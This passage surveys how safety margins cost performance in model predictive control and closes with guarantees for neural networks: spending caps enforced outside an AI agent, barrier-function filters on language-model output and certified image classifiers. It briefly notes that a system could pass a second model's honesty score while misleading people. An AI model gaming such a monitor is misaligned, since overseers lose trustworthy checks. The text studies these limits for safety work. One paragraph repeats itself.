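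They tested this on a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable selection from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item could weigh up to 10 percent more or less than its stated weight. Protecting against every weight being wrong reduced the selection's value by 5.5 percent. Protecting against about 37 wrong weights reduced it by 1.54 percent and kept the probability of exceeding the limit below 0.57 percent. A designer who accepts that risk avoids more than two-thirds of the loss.

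The result was less attractive for PILOT4, a standard test problem for optimisation software, where a bound of 10⁻⁴ on the probability of violation worsened the objective by about 7 percent. PILOT4 has few uncertain terms in each constraint, so errors have less chance to cancel. The sum of n independent errors typically grows with √n, because positive and negative errors partly cancel, while the worst case grows with n. For a bound of 10⁻⁴, a constraint with 200 uncertain terms needs protection against about 54 of them, or 27 percent. With 20 terms it needs protection against about 18, or nearly 90 percent, and with ten it needs protection against all of them.

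The corridor robot is closer to PILOT4 than to the knapsack. Its latest slip counts in full, the one before it counts half and the one before that a quarter, so its error varies much like the sum of three equal slips. This is why a violation rate of 0.1 percent still requires 80 percent of the worst-case margin.

Whether the errors are independent matters as much as the number of terms. If the knapsack's weights all come from one scale that reads 5 percent low, every item is heavier than recorded and the errors don't cancel.

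D'Andreagiovanni, Felici and Lacalandra (2016), in *Revisiting the use of Robust Optimization for optimal energy offering*, applied the method to power companies that must decide how much electricity to offer before they know the price. Γ was the number of hours in the day whose price might fall to its worst level. They used four weeks of prices to choose offers for 15 Italian generating units, tested the offers on the following week, and repeated this through 2014. Protecting between 1 and 4 of the 24 hours gave the best results. For the smallest unit, when no past prices were excluded as outliers, the best setting earned 5.8 percent more than no protection and 40.5 percent more than full protection. For one of the larger units, full protection reduced earnings by about €12 million.

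D'Andreagiovanni and colleagues picked the best Γ after seeing the profits in the test weeks, which makes partial protection look better than it should. In one case, no protection even came out 0.1 percent ahead. We can also learn little about safety limits from the low values of Γ. With 24 independent prices, raising Γ from 1 to 4 lowers the upper bound on the probability of doing worse than planned from 50 to 27 percent. A company can accept that risk because good days make up for bad ones, but they can't make up for a collision.

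### What a looser limit gains

Relaxing a limit sometimes gains almost nothing. In *Optimal operation of microgrids with risk-constrained state of charge*, Lei, Hans and Sopasakis (2021) simulated a week on a small isolated power grid with solar panels, a battery and a fuel-burning generator. The controller tried to keep the battery between a quarter and three-quarters charged to slow its ageing. They set the permitted rate of violations at 10, 20 or 50 percent for each end of the range. The charge was outside the range in 2.7, 3.6 and 12.8 percent of the 336 half-hour steps, respectively.

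The observed rates are lower partly because the chance constraint applies separately to every predicted step. When the battery is half full, it is not at risk of breaking either limit, so the violation probability permitted at that step goes unused.

The average cost was 3.36 with no violations permitted, 3.35 with 10 or 20 percent permitted, and 3.30 with 50 percent. The loosest setting saved less than 2 percent, and the generator switched on or off 39 times instead of 15. The cost includes fuel, switching and unused solar power, but not the battery wear that the limit was meant to prevent. On these figures, there is little reason to relax the limit.

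A chance constraint also doesn't restrict how far the system goes past its limit. Lei and colleagues tried an alternative, average value-at-risk, which restricts the average of the worst ε share of cases. For the corridor robot at ε = 5%, the average error in the worst 5% of cases is 0.63 metres. Using 0.63 instead of 0.54 as the margin cuts the actual violation rate to about 2%. In the microgrid, average value-at-risk reduced the violations at the 50% setting from 43 to 18, at a cost of 3.33. The largest overruns in the study occurred under the ordinary chance constraint.

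In other systems, a small concession helps but a slightly larger one ruins the guarantee. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) considers tasks such as reaching a goal without entering a forbidden area. Its method first computes, for each part of the space, a set of inputs and a guaranteed probability of success. While the system runs, a model predictive controller picks the input from the set that uses the least energy. A wider set gives the controller more ways to save energy but weakens the guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold for every input in the set.

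In a simulation of a car steering around obstacles, the guaranteed probability of success was 99.7 percent when only one input was permitted. As the set of permitted inputs widened, the guarantee fell to 99.5 percent, then 99.2 percent, then 12.1 percent. The average cost fell by 2.3 percent over the first two steps, then rose to 8 percent above its starting value. A designer who had tried only the first three settings would have had no warning of the sharp drop in the guarantee at the fourth.

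Riccardi and colleagues recommend the setting just before the drop, which they describe as a large gain for a small loss. But going from 99.7 to 99.2 percent more than doubles the permitted failure rate, from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, and whether that loss is small depends on the consequences of a failure.

Their most striking saving came from a simulated car with a weak engine climbing out of a valley. Widening the set lowered the guarantee from 99.1 to 98.7 percent and cut energy use by more than half. The comparison controller had ignored energy use, so much of the saving probably came from taking energy into account at all. Widening the set further lowered the guarantee to 96.4 and then 74.4 percent but saved no more energy.

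### When the distribution is wrong

A quantile margin can fail even when the engineer has measured every slip correctly. Suppose the corridor robot uses the exact 1 percent margin of 0.69 metres, but a wheel fault makes all the slips on a given day identical. Over many days, slips are still equally likely to take any value between half a metre back and half a metre forward. Within a day, they no longer cancel, and the error settles at twice the size of the slip. The 1-metre margin would still keep the robot from passing the wall. With the 0.69-metre margin, a robot that plans to wait at its tightened limit will be past the wall on about 16 percent of days, and will stay there all day.

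Designers can guard against this kind of mistake by requiring the limit to hold for every distribution in a set, called an ambiguity set. *Wasserstein Tube MPC with Exact Uncertainty Propagation* (Aolaritei, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) includes every distribution within a chosen radius of a sample of recorded disturbances. The distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, counting how much probability has to move and how far. With a radius of zero, the controller treats the sample as the exact distribution of disturbances. As the radius grows, the margin approaches that of ordinary tube MPC.

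In simulations with 10 to 50 recorded disturbance sequences, a larger radius led to fewer violations and a higher cost, though the cost stayed below that of ordinary tube MPC. The radius affected the violation rate more than the number of recordings did, and increasing it required no extra computation, so it is a practical setting to adjust when data are scarce. The designer must choose it as well as ε. Formulas can give a radius large enough to include the true distribution with high probability, but they assume that the recordings are representative.

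A wider ambiguity set doesn't always reduce performance. McAllister and Mohajerin Esfahani (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, studied controllers that all respect hard limits and differ only in the distributions used to estimate cost. They proved that, with a common way of estimating the cost beyond the planning horizon, the long-run average cost is the same for every ambiguity set, so the extra caution neither helps nor hurts in the long run. The proof doesn't cover chance constraints, where a larger set also enlarges the margin.

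### How risk adds up over time

A violation rate means little without a unit of time. If a system has a 1 percent chance of breaking its limit at every step, and the steps are independent, it has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of breaking it at least once in 100 steps. The corridor robot makes one move a second, so in an hour of waiting at its tightened limit, it would cross the real one 36 times on average.

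Half of each error the robot makes carries over to the next step, so its violations come in clusters. The chance of at least one violation is therefore somewhat lower than the 63 percent that independent errors would give, but the average number of violations stays the same.

To limit the risk over a whole task, the designer can divide the allowance among the steps. A 1 percent risk over 100 steps allows 0.01 percent per step. The total risk then stays within 1 percent whether or not the steps are independent, because the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the sum of the probabilities for each step. For the corridor robot, the exact margin rises from 0.69 to 0.87 metres. The Gaussian formula gives 1.24 metres, which is again more than the worst case.

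Over longer periods the advantage of a chance constraint can disappear. To keep the risk at 1 percent over a year of continuous waiting at the limit, the corridor robot would need a margin within 3 centimetres of the full metre that a hard guarantee requires. The designer might as well choose the hard guarantee, which doesn't depend on the distribution of the disturbance. If the disturbance has no upper bound, a hard guarantee is impossible, and the margin needed for the chance constraint keeps growing with the length of service.

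Regulators often state a tolerable risk per year or per hour of operation, while researchers apply ε, the allowed violation rate, to whatever their method can handle. Lei and colleagues apply it to each predicted step, and Capone and colleagues to the long-run share of time spent outside the limit. Bujarbaruah and colleagues apply it to a ten-step task, and Riccardi and colleagues to a task of any length. Two controllers with the same stated violation rate of 1 percent could therefore differ by a factor of hundreds in how often they hit something.

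Counting failures over complete runs avoids this confusion. In *Risk-Constrained MPPI Tuning with Update-Aware MA-ES Racing*, Kimiaei, Khalili-Amirabadi and Jalaeian-Farimani (2026) tune controllers for simulated wheeled robots, counting a whole run as a failure if a specified safety failure occurs at any point in it. They compare many candidate settings over repeated noisy runs, then test the best one, unchanged, on fresh runs, because luck probably contributed to its first result. Their confidence statements apply only to the mix of starting positions, obstacles and sensor errors they assumed, and they make no claim about safety on real hardware.

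By the sampling rule above, an engineer who wants to be 99.9 percent confident that a controller fails in fewer than 1 percent of its runs needs 688 complete runs without a failure. If each run lasts ten minutes, that takes about 115 hours, and the engineer has to start again whenever someone changes the controller.

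## Measuring what the margin costs in engineered systems

Engineers measure how much performance a safety margin gives up by comparing a controller that has the margin with a baseline on the same task, under the same disturbances. Both have to run in closed loop, measuring, acting and replanning at every step. Comparing only the predicted performance of their first plans would make a nominal controller look better than it is, because its plan leaves out disturbances. The choice of baseline can even determine whether the margin appears to reduce performance at all.

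### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the corridor robot has to wait as close as possible to a line across the floor at 10 metres, without crossing it. It can slip by up to half a metre in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely. The score is its average distance short of the line, with any overshoot counted as negative.

| Controller | Average distance short of the line | Time spent over the line |
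|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 m | 0% |
| Nominal | 0 m | 50% |
| Tube MPC, gain −1 | 0.5 m | 0% |
| Tube MPC, gain −0.5 | 1 m | 0% |

A controller with perfect foresight adjusts each command for the slip that will follow. The nominal controller targets the line and lands up to half a metre on either side of it. Tube MPC with a gain of −1 targets 9.5 metres, and no controller without foresight can do better under a hard guarantee.

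A gain of −0.5 loses 1 metre compared with either of the first two controllers and half a metre compared with the best guaranteed controller. That half-metre is the avoidable part of the conservatism, and the half-metre between the best guaranteed controller and perfect foresight is necessary.

Perfect foresight can make the necessary part look too large, because it also removes losses unrelated to the constraint. A robot that only had to stop near a mark in the middle of an open floor would miss it by 25 centimetres on average, but with perfect foresight it would hit the mark every time.

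For most machines, nobody knows how well the best guaranteed controller would perform. Bujarbaruah, Rosolia and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust MPC for Linear Systems with Parametric and Additive Uncertainty* that finding it is NP-hard even for a linear system with simple additive disturbances, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Researchers therefore compare one guaranteed controller with another. If both give the same guarantee but one performs worse, the difference was avoidable. The better one may also be more conservative than it needs to be.

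### One method against five baselines

*Closed-loop Performance Optimization of Model Predictive Control with Robustness Guarantees* (Zuliani, Balta and Lygeros, 2024) tunes a controller's margins and cost weights by simulating its closed loop. The method first ignores disturbances, calculates how each setting affects the final cost and adjusts the settings to lower that cost. It then simulates several hundred sampled disturbance sequences, picks the one that causes the worst constraint violation and changes the settings as little as possible to remove it. This second step repeats until no sample causes a violation.

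The tuned controller never broke a limit in 1,000 fresh runs of each of three simulated systems: a cart balancing a pendulum, a four-rotor aircraft and a small linear system.

| System | Baseline | Cost relative to the baseline | Baseline runs that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | Tuned without disturbances | +12.5% | 100% |
| Cart | Nominal, nonlinear model | +10.1% | 100% |
| Aircraft | Tuned without disturbances | +0.4% | 100% |
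| Aircraft | Nonlinear tube MPC | −5.7% | 0% |
| Linear system | Tube MPC | −50.4% | 0% |

The same method raises the cost by an eighth or halves it, depending on the baseline. The increases measure what protection adds to the cost of controllers that nobody could use if the limit has to hold. The savings are relative to other ways of providing protection.

Cost alone leaves out much of what happened in these tests. Both nominal controllers for the cart broke a limit in every run, so a count of failed runs would rate them as equally bad, but the total violation was 0.65 for one and 10.8 for the other.

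A cost comparison also omits the cases in which a controller can't find a plan. Zuliani and colleagues couldn't construct the nonlinear tube controller for the cart because the design equations had no solution. For the aircraft, they had to remove the noise and cut the uncertainty in two model parameters from 20 to 11.5 percent before the tube design worked. So the tube controller's cost was 6 percent higher than theirs on an easier problem. A fuller comparison would also record the largest disturbance each method can handle, the set of starting states from which it can find a plan, and its computing time.

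### How much of the 50 percent was avoidable

The linear system showed the largest reduction in cost, from 435.1 with tube MPC to 215.6 with the tuned controller. Neither controller violated the constraints. The tube controller was the 2005 version, which lets the planner choose where its planned path starts. The two controllers don't offer the same guarantee, so the difference doesn't show that half of tube MPC's cost was avoidable conservatism.

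Tube MPC has a hard guarantee, while the tuned controller satisfies only a chance constraint. Zuliani and colleagues prove that it violates constraints in at most 6.3 percent of runs on average, with a one-in-a-million chance that unrepresentative samples made this bound wrong. None of their 1,000 fresh runs had a violation, which puts the rate below about 1.4 percent at the same level of confidence. Both bounds hold only if future disturbances follow the distribution that produced the samples.

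The two controllers also differed in their tuning and in how far ahead they planned. The score counted only how far the state was from its target, and Zuliani and colleagues tuned the planner's weights to lower it. They don't report tuning the tube controller the same way. But their controller planned 5 steps ahead and the tube controller planned 15, which would normally favour the tube controller.

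A fairer test would tune the tube controller's weights for the same score without changing its worst-case margins. Any remaining gap would come from the margins. Part of that gap would be the benefit of accepting a weaker guarantee, so the test would give only an upper limit on how much avoidable conservatism the new margins had removed.

### A year of rain in a sewer network

Many cities carry rain and wastewater in the same pipes, which overflow into rivers during heavy storms. Svensen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Model Predictive Control of Urban Drainage Systems Considering Uncertainty*, simulated a year of rain on Astlingen, a standard test network with six storage tanks that together hold 5,900 cubic metres. Every five minutes, the controller planned the flows for the next 100 minutes. They tested two forms of model predictive control (MPC), tube MPC and MPC with chance constraints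 that had to hold with 90 percent probability, against a baseline controller that treated its forecast as certain. In the runs without forecast bias, the expected inflow equalled the actual inflow, so the baseline effectively had perfect foresight of the rain.

Annual overflow under the two protected controllers usually differed by about 1,000 cubic metres, or 0.3 percent, with slightly less under the chance constraints. Their margins differed much more. Tube MPC prepared for inflows three standard deviations above the forecast, while a 90 percent chance constraint covers only 1.28 if forecast errors follow a bell curve. Tube MPC therefore kept room for at least 2.3 times as much unexpected water.

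This large difference in margins probably had so little effect because once a storm has filled the tanks, the excess overflows whatever the controller does. Svensen and colleagues also made the margin soft, letting the planner use it up at a penalty, because no controller can guarantee that a sewer will never overflow. Per cubic metre, that penalty was between 100 and 1,000 times smaller than the penalty for an overflow, so it did little to stop the planner from using up the margin to avoid a spill. The 0.3 percent is the loss from a margin that the controller could give up, and a hard limit could cause a much larger loss.

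The total also does not show where the water went. Some of Astlingen's overflows enter a small creek and others a river, and the operators prefer the river. Tube MPC held more water upstream and distributed the overflow less well. Someone responsible for the creek would judge the loss from using it to be greater than 0.3 percent.

Svensen and colleagues then gave the controllers biased forecasts, with inflows up to 20 percent too high or too low, or shifted by up to five times the average inflow. Tube MPC was less sensitive to both kinds of error. With the largest shifts, the chance-constrained controller's overflow became significantly worse. Chance constraints work slightly better when the forecast is good, but tube MPC is safer if the forecast might be badly wrong. Computing time hardly matters here, since both controllers took about a tenth of a second per plan, compared with 0.06 seconds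 for the baseline.

### Buying a smaller tube with computation

A tighter tube sacrifices less performance without weakening the guarantee, provided the controller has time to compute it. Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019), in *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, compared the sizes of several tubes at the end of a 14-step plan for a simulated mass on a spring. The stiffness and damping were uncertain, and a disturbance also pushed on the mass.

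| Method | Variables to optimise | Tube size |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal controller | 14 | none |
| Simplified formula | 30 | 2.48 |
| Köhler and colleagues' formula | 30 | 0.87 |
| Flexible tube, whose sides move separately | 266 | 0.83 |
| Homothetic tube | 18,173 | 0.75 |

The biggest improvement needs no extra variables. An error in the estimated stiffness matters more when the spring is stretched further, so Köhler and colleagues calculate its effect along the planned path. The simplified formula replaces part of this calculation with a general bound that is often far too large. Their formula shrinks the tube by 65 percent but raises the number of inequalities the planner must satisfy from 336 to 1,092.

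Going from 30 variables to 18,173 shrinks the tube by only another 14 percent. Köhler and colleagues centred all the tubes on the same path for easy comparison, which may understate what the two most elaborate ones can do. They also stress that these trade-offs vary a lot from problem to problem. Tube size is only an indirect measure of lost performance, since a smaller tube improves performance only if the old one was limiting it.

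Bujarbaruah and colleagues do much of the computation before the controller runs, calculating how strongly errors in the model could affect any planned path. The online planner uses these numbers to set a margin that grows with the size of the planned states and inputs. For a three-step plan, their controller took 11 milliseconds, compared with 206 for a tube MPC. When the planner can't find a new plan, the controller follows the rest of the last plan that worked, which keeps the guarantee.

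They also report that their controller works from a set of starting states about 4 percent larger than the tube controller's. However, they estimated the tube controller's set from a grid of 100 starting states, which misses any area between the last point that works and the first that fails, while they solved for the edge of their own set directly. A 4 percent difference is therefore too small to mean much, and the gain in speed is the more convincing result.

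They solved for the edge of their own set directly, so a difference of 4 percent is too small to mean much. The gain in speed is more convincing.

### Margins that vary and margins that learn

A fixed margin has to be large enough for the worst conditions the machine will meet. *Performance Analysis of Adaptive Dynamic Tube MPC* (Morozov, Lusk and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this limits a physical pendulum driven by two propellers. The arm had to swing through two and a half turns, staying within 0.2 radians of its planned path for most of the swing and within 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) for half a turn.

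Air drag was the main uncertainty, and its effect grows with the square of the speed. To meet the tightest tolerance everywhere, the fixed-tube controller had to keep the arm slow for the whole swing. The other controller planned the size of the tube and the strength of its corrections together with the path, so it slowed down only near where the tolerance was tightest. Over ten trials, its average top speed was 78 percent higher, it reached the target in 1.31 seconds instead of 1.90, and it used 34 percent less control effort. Its average tracking error more than doubled, from 0.77 to 1.78 degrees, but the tolerances allowed that.

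Both controllers rest on the same kind of worst-case bound, so most of this gain came from removing avoidable conservatism. The size of the gain depends on how uneven the task is. When Morozov and colleagues instead added a random disturbance over part of the swing, the varying tube shortened the time to the target by only 10 percent.

A controller can also shrink its margin by learning about the machine. Suppose worn wheels make the corridor robot cover somewhere between 80 and 120 percent of each commanded distance, before slip of up to half a metre in either direction. The controller commands a 2-metre move, and the robot travels 1.3 metres. Even with the maximum slip, the robot would have gone further if its wheels delivered more than 90 percent, so the range shrinks to between 80 and 90 percent. A move of exactly 2 metres would not have narrowed the range.

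This method keeps the hard guarantee because it discards only values that the measurements have ruled out. But the guarantee depends on the disturbance bound. If slips can exceed half a metre, the robot may discard the true value and then plan with too small a margin.

In Köhler and colleagues' simulation, this kind of learning added about 2 percent to the computing time and clearly improved tracking. They set the true stiffness and damping at the edges of their ranges, which gives a controller more to learn than values in the middle would. On the pendulum, learning removed 89 percent of the uncertainty about drag, and the average top speed rose from 8.1 to 14.6 radians per second. Without learning, the controller reached 13.1 when the drag bounds were similarly low, so most of the improvement came from a better estimate of the drag.

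### Racing at the limit of grip

A racing car spends much of each lap close to the limit of its tyres, so keeping a safety margin should slow it considerably. In *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis*, Bongard, Krieger and Lohmann (2025) add one variable to the planner, the tube size σ, which sets the margin. It changes at the rate −aσ + f, where a is how quickly the controller shrinks an error and f is the uncertainty that the current manoeuvre adds. Hard cornering increases f, so the planner can reduce the margin it needs by slowing down. The margin is zero at the start of each plan, which leaves the car's full grip available for the next command.

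The researchers simulated the Yas Marina circuit with tyre parameters 5 percent worse than the planner assumed and a constant push of 200 newtons, though they had computed the margin for errors of only 2.5 percent and 150 newtons. The nominal controller overestimated the grip, strayed from its path and broke its limits, while the protected controller stayed within them. In another test, they halved the rear tyres' maximum grip along part of a corner. The nominal car spun and didn't recover, but the protected car, which had been going more slowly, recovered quickly.

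The margin raised the median planning time from 1.86 to 2.25 milliseconds, or 21 percent. The 99th percentile fell from 3.81 to 3.46 milliseconds, because the nominal planner often had numerical problems at its limits. The slow cases matter more than the median for a computer that must always finish on time, and by that measure the margin did not slow planning.

The paper gives no lap times, so the loss of speed when the tyres behave as expected is unknown. The tests also do not provide a hard guarantee, because Bongard and colleagues kept the assumed uncertainty small to avoid excessive caution, softened the limits on position and acceleration, and relied partly on simulated manoeuvres to check how quickly errors shrink.

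A better model can also reduce the performance lost to the safety margin. Bongard, Jank and colleagues (2026) write that the margin can be smaller when the model is closer to the real car, in *Robust Nonlinear Trajectory Tracking Control for Autonomous Racing on Three-Dimensional Tracks*. They added the forces caused by a track's changing slope to the planner's model and simulated 20 scenarios at Monza. The car strayed less from its path than with a flat-track model and remained stable at higher acceleration limits. Average planning time stayed at about 3.4 milliseconds. They didn't test how much speed the car would gain from a smaller margin.

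### When the nominal controller is enough

Sometimes no added margin is needed, because a nominal controller already corrects for disturbances each time it replans. McAllister and Rawlings compared this built-in robustness with that of stochastic MPC, which minimises the expected cost, and of an idealised form of tube MPC, which minimises the nominal cost within tightened constraints.

The analysis uses more than one definition of robustness. The strictest requires the system's distance from its target to stay below the sum of two terms for every possible sequence of disturbances. One term depends on the starting distance and fades with time, and the other depends on the largest disturbance so far. A weaker definition limits only the average distance, with a bound that depends on the variance of the disturbances.

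The difference can be large. Suppose a system multiplies its distance from the target by either 0.7 or 1.1 at each step, with equal probability. The average squared distance falls by 15 percent per step, so the system is robust on average. But a run of twenty 1.1s, which has about a one-in-a-million chance, leaves it 6.7 times as far away as it started.

McAllister and Rawlings proved that the nominal controller meets both definitions when the disturbances are small enough. The tightened controller meets both for the whole set of disturbances it was designed for. Stochastic MPC meets the weaker definition, but for nonlinear systems it may not meet the strict one, even if its model of the disturbances is exact. Planning with probabilities therefore doesn't guarantee more robustness than ignoring them.

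An engineer still has to find out whether a particular machine meets the "small enough" condition in the proofs. The proofs also assume that disturbances are independent and average to zero, which a biased rain forecast would violate. A system can also stay near its target and still cross a nearby limit. A nominal controller is a reasonable choice if the machine normally operates well away from its limits, or if crossing one briefly does little harm.

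### What predicts the price

Optimisation theory offers a rough estimate of how much a safety margin will reduce performance before anyone builds the protected controller. Moving a limit inward by a small distance Δ worsens the best plan's objective value by about λΔ, where λ is the limit's shadow price. Many model predictive control (MPC) solvers compute λ along with the plan. For convex problems, which include most linear MPC, the true loss is at least λΔ.

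The shadow price is zero whenever the plan stays clear of the limit. A corridor robot that delivers boxes to a shelf at 5 metres needs the same margin from the wall as one that delivers to 10 metres, but loses nothing by keeping it. A reserve of motor power usually has a shadow price above zero, because the robot can use full speed on almost every trip. An engineer can record the shadow prices during a normal day of operation to see which margins are likely to reduce capability most.

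In Zuliani and colleagues' results, without protection, the cart exceeded its limits by 16 percent and the aircraft by 2 percent. Protection raised the cart's cost by 12.5 percent and the aircraft's by 0.4 percent. Two systems can't establish a rule, but it makes sense that a controller that relies heavily on exceeding its limits loses more performance when it has to stay within them.

Safety margins also tend to reduce capability a lot when disturbances are large compared with the available range, or when a fixed margin has to cover widely varying conditions. Better models and learning help most when the uncertainty comes from something constant, such as an unknown drag coefficient, but they can do little about gusts or slips that are different every time.

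Nearly all of these figures come from simulation. Of these experiments, only Morozov and colleagues' used a physical machine, a laboratory pendulum. In a simulation, researchers choose the disturbances, often from the same set used to compute the margin. Real machines also have delays, wear and faults outside that set. Allowing for these requires a larger margin, which reduces performance further, but they also make the nominal controller perform worse. Finding out which effect is larger requires running both controllers on the same machine. Bongard and colleagues were preparing their controller for a full-size racing car, where comparing lap times with and without the margin would directly measure how much it slows the car.

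## Extending guarantees to neural networks

Engineers can reason about a pendulum or a sewer because a few equations describe its behaviour. A neural network is also an equation, a fixed sequence of multiplications and simple nonlinear steps, but it can contain billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand. A hard guarantee on a network needs a written specification of the limit, a stated set of inputs or situations, and a proof that the limit holds for the whole set. For the corridor robot, these were a wall at 10 metres, slips of up to half a metre, and the argument that the error never leaves the tube.

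### Which limits anyone can write down

Suppose an AI agent may spend up to £500 a month. That limit is a single inequality on the sum of its payments. A payment service outside the model can keep the running total and refuse any request that would exceed the limit. Proving that the agent stays within the limit then requires checking only a few lines of ordinary code, and the proof holds whatever the model outputs, as long as the agent can pay only through the service. File access works the same way if the operating system checks each request against a list of permitted folders.

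Such a proof still has to describe the service as it actually runs. If the agent has spent £450 and sends two requests for £40 at once, a service that checks both before recording either will approve both, and the total will reach £530. Even within the cap, the agent can buy the wrong things or persuade a colleague to pay.

A limit on a robot arm's joint angle is just as easy to write down, but enforcing it, like making a robot brake before a wall, requires a model of the robot's motion and a safety margin.

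Nobody has found a comparable inequality for "do not deceive". Deception depends on what information the system holds and what the listener will conclude, so it can't be identified from a statement's truth or falsity alone. A developer can substitute something measurable, such as a second model's honesty score, but then the proof covers only the score, and a system could satisfy it while misleading people in ways the second model misses. Better proof methods don't solve this problem, which is known as the specification problem.

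### Filters around an unverified controller

An engineer can guarantee a robot's behaviour by checking each command before it reaches the motors, without proving anything about the neural network that drives the robot. Control barrier functions are a common way to build this check.

1. Write a function h(x) that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. For the corridor robot, h = 10 − x, the distance left to the wall.

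2. Choose γ, the largest fraction of that distance the robot may use up in one step. The rule is h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

3. Work out which commands obey the rule whatever the disturbance. With slips of up to half a metre, the answer is u ≤ γ(10 − x) − 0.5.

4. Let the network's command through if it obeys, and otherwise replace it with the nearest command that does.

If h is at least zero now, the rule keeps it at least zero after the next step, so the robot never passes the wall. With γ = 0.5, if the robot is at 7 metres and the network proposes a 2-metre move, the filter cuts the move to 1 metre. If the network keeps proposing moves towards the wall, the robot eventually hovers around 9 metres, which leaves the same margin as tube MPC with a gain of −0.5. With γ = 1, the margin is half a metre, the smallest possible. For a robot with momentum, h has to include the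 stopping distance, and finding a suitable h for a complicated machine takes most of the effort.

The filter also needs an accurate estimate of the robot's position. Suppose a second neural network estimates from camera images that the robot is 40 centimetres further from the wall than it really is. With γ = 0.5 the robot can then end up 40 centimetres past the wall. The engineer can add 40 centimetres to the margin, but only if someone has found a bound on the camera network's error.

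*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies this kind of filter to text generation. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and h is a score that a second model gives the text. Before the language model adds a token, the filter removes candidates that would lower the score too fast. With γ = 0.5, a score of 0.4 may fall to 0.2 in one step but no lower. The paper reported that the method reduced the number of interventions needed.

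The guarantee is weaker than the robot's in two ways. First, it applies only to the score, which may rate a harmful text as acceptable. Second, a sentence can reach a point where every sensible next word breaks the rule, whereas the robot can always back away from the wall. Recursive feasibility is lost again, and no terminal set is available here to prevent it.

### What a certified image classifier proves

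Researchers have measured guarantees on neural networks themselves most thoroughly in image classifiers. Attackers can often make an ordinary classifier change its answer by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. A certified classifier comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter its answer for a particular image.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that checking this completely after training is NP-complete for a common type of network, so it can be impractical for large networks. Many researchers therefore build networks that make the proof easy. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If no layer stretches distances, neither does the whole network, so L is at most 1.

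Computing the certificate then takes one run of the network. Suppose the network scores an image 3.1 for "cat" and 2.4 for "dog", a gap of 0.7. Moving the image by a distance of 1 moves the list of scores by at most L. The gap shrinks fastest when the cat score falls as the dog score rises, at a rate of at most L√2. If L is 1, the gap can't close within a distance of 0.7/√2, or about 0.49.

A large gap guarantees nothing unless L is known. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 on one image, but the gap vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded classifier certified a distance of 0.24 on the same image.

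Randomized smoothing works on any classifier, including those not designed to be verified. It adds random noise of size σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and picks the most common label. If a share p of all possible noisy copies would get that label, no change to the image smaller than σ times the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution can alter the result. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99 percent, that distance is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. Engineers can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee has a small chance, typically 0.1 percent, of being wrong.

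*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the Lipschitz results below. The smoothing result is a fixed-noise baseline from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025). ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10 contains tiny photographs in ten categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose label is proven not to change within the stated distance.

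| Method | Images | Distance | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Smoothing, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet | 1 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

These distances are small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to change one colour value in one pixel from its minimum to its maximum. The same distance spread evenly over a standard ImageNet picture changes every value by less than one of the 255 steps that a screen can show.

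Smoothing does much better at a distance of 1, partly because it can use a large classifier that is already trained. However, certification takes a lot of computing time. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports 14 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 noisy copies. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of over 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 copies each, or nearly two minutes an image.

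The noise level σ sets the margin. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers ordinary accuracy on ImageNet from 74.4 to 56.0 percent, but certified accuracy at a distance of 2 rises from zero to 24.0 percent. The margin can vary, as the pendulum's tube does. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* chooses the noise separately for each image, and after further training it kept 74.0 percent ordinary accuracy with 17.0 percent certified at a distance of 2. At a distance of 1 it certified 48.0 percent, less than the fixed setting's 52.4.

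### How much accuracy the proof costs

A certified 57 percent on ImageNet is 34 points below the 91 percent scored by the best ordinary classifier in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), but much of that gap may come from comparing models with different architectures. Bunzel studied 186 classifiers trained to resist attacks but without certificates. On ImageNet, they averaged 17.9 points below the best ordinary model, but only 8.5 points below ordinary models with the same architecture.

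Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) make a closer comparison in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* by training one network design in two ways. The uncertified version trained on attacked images. The certified version learned to imitate the uncertified one on attacked images and also trained on worst-case bounds, which the method computes by replacing each colour value with a range and passing the ranges through the network. The attacker may change each value by up to 2 or 8 steps out of 255.

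| Largest change | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Uncertified | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Uncertified | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The zeros mean that the proof software couldn't produce a proof for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. The uncertified network resists the standard attacks better than the certified one, so the zeros don't mean it is fragile.

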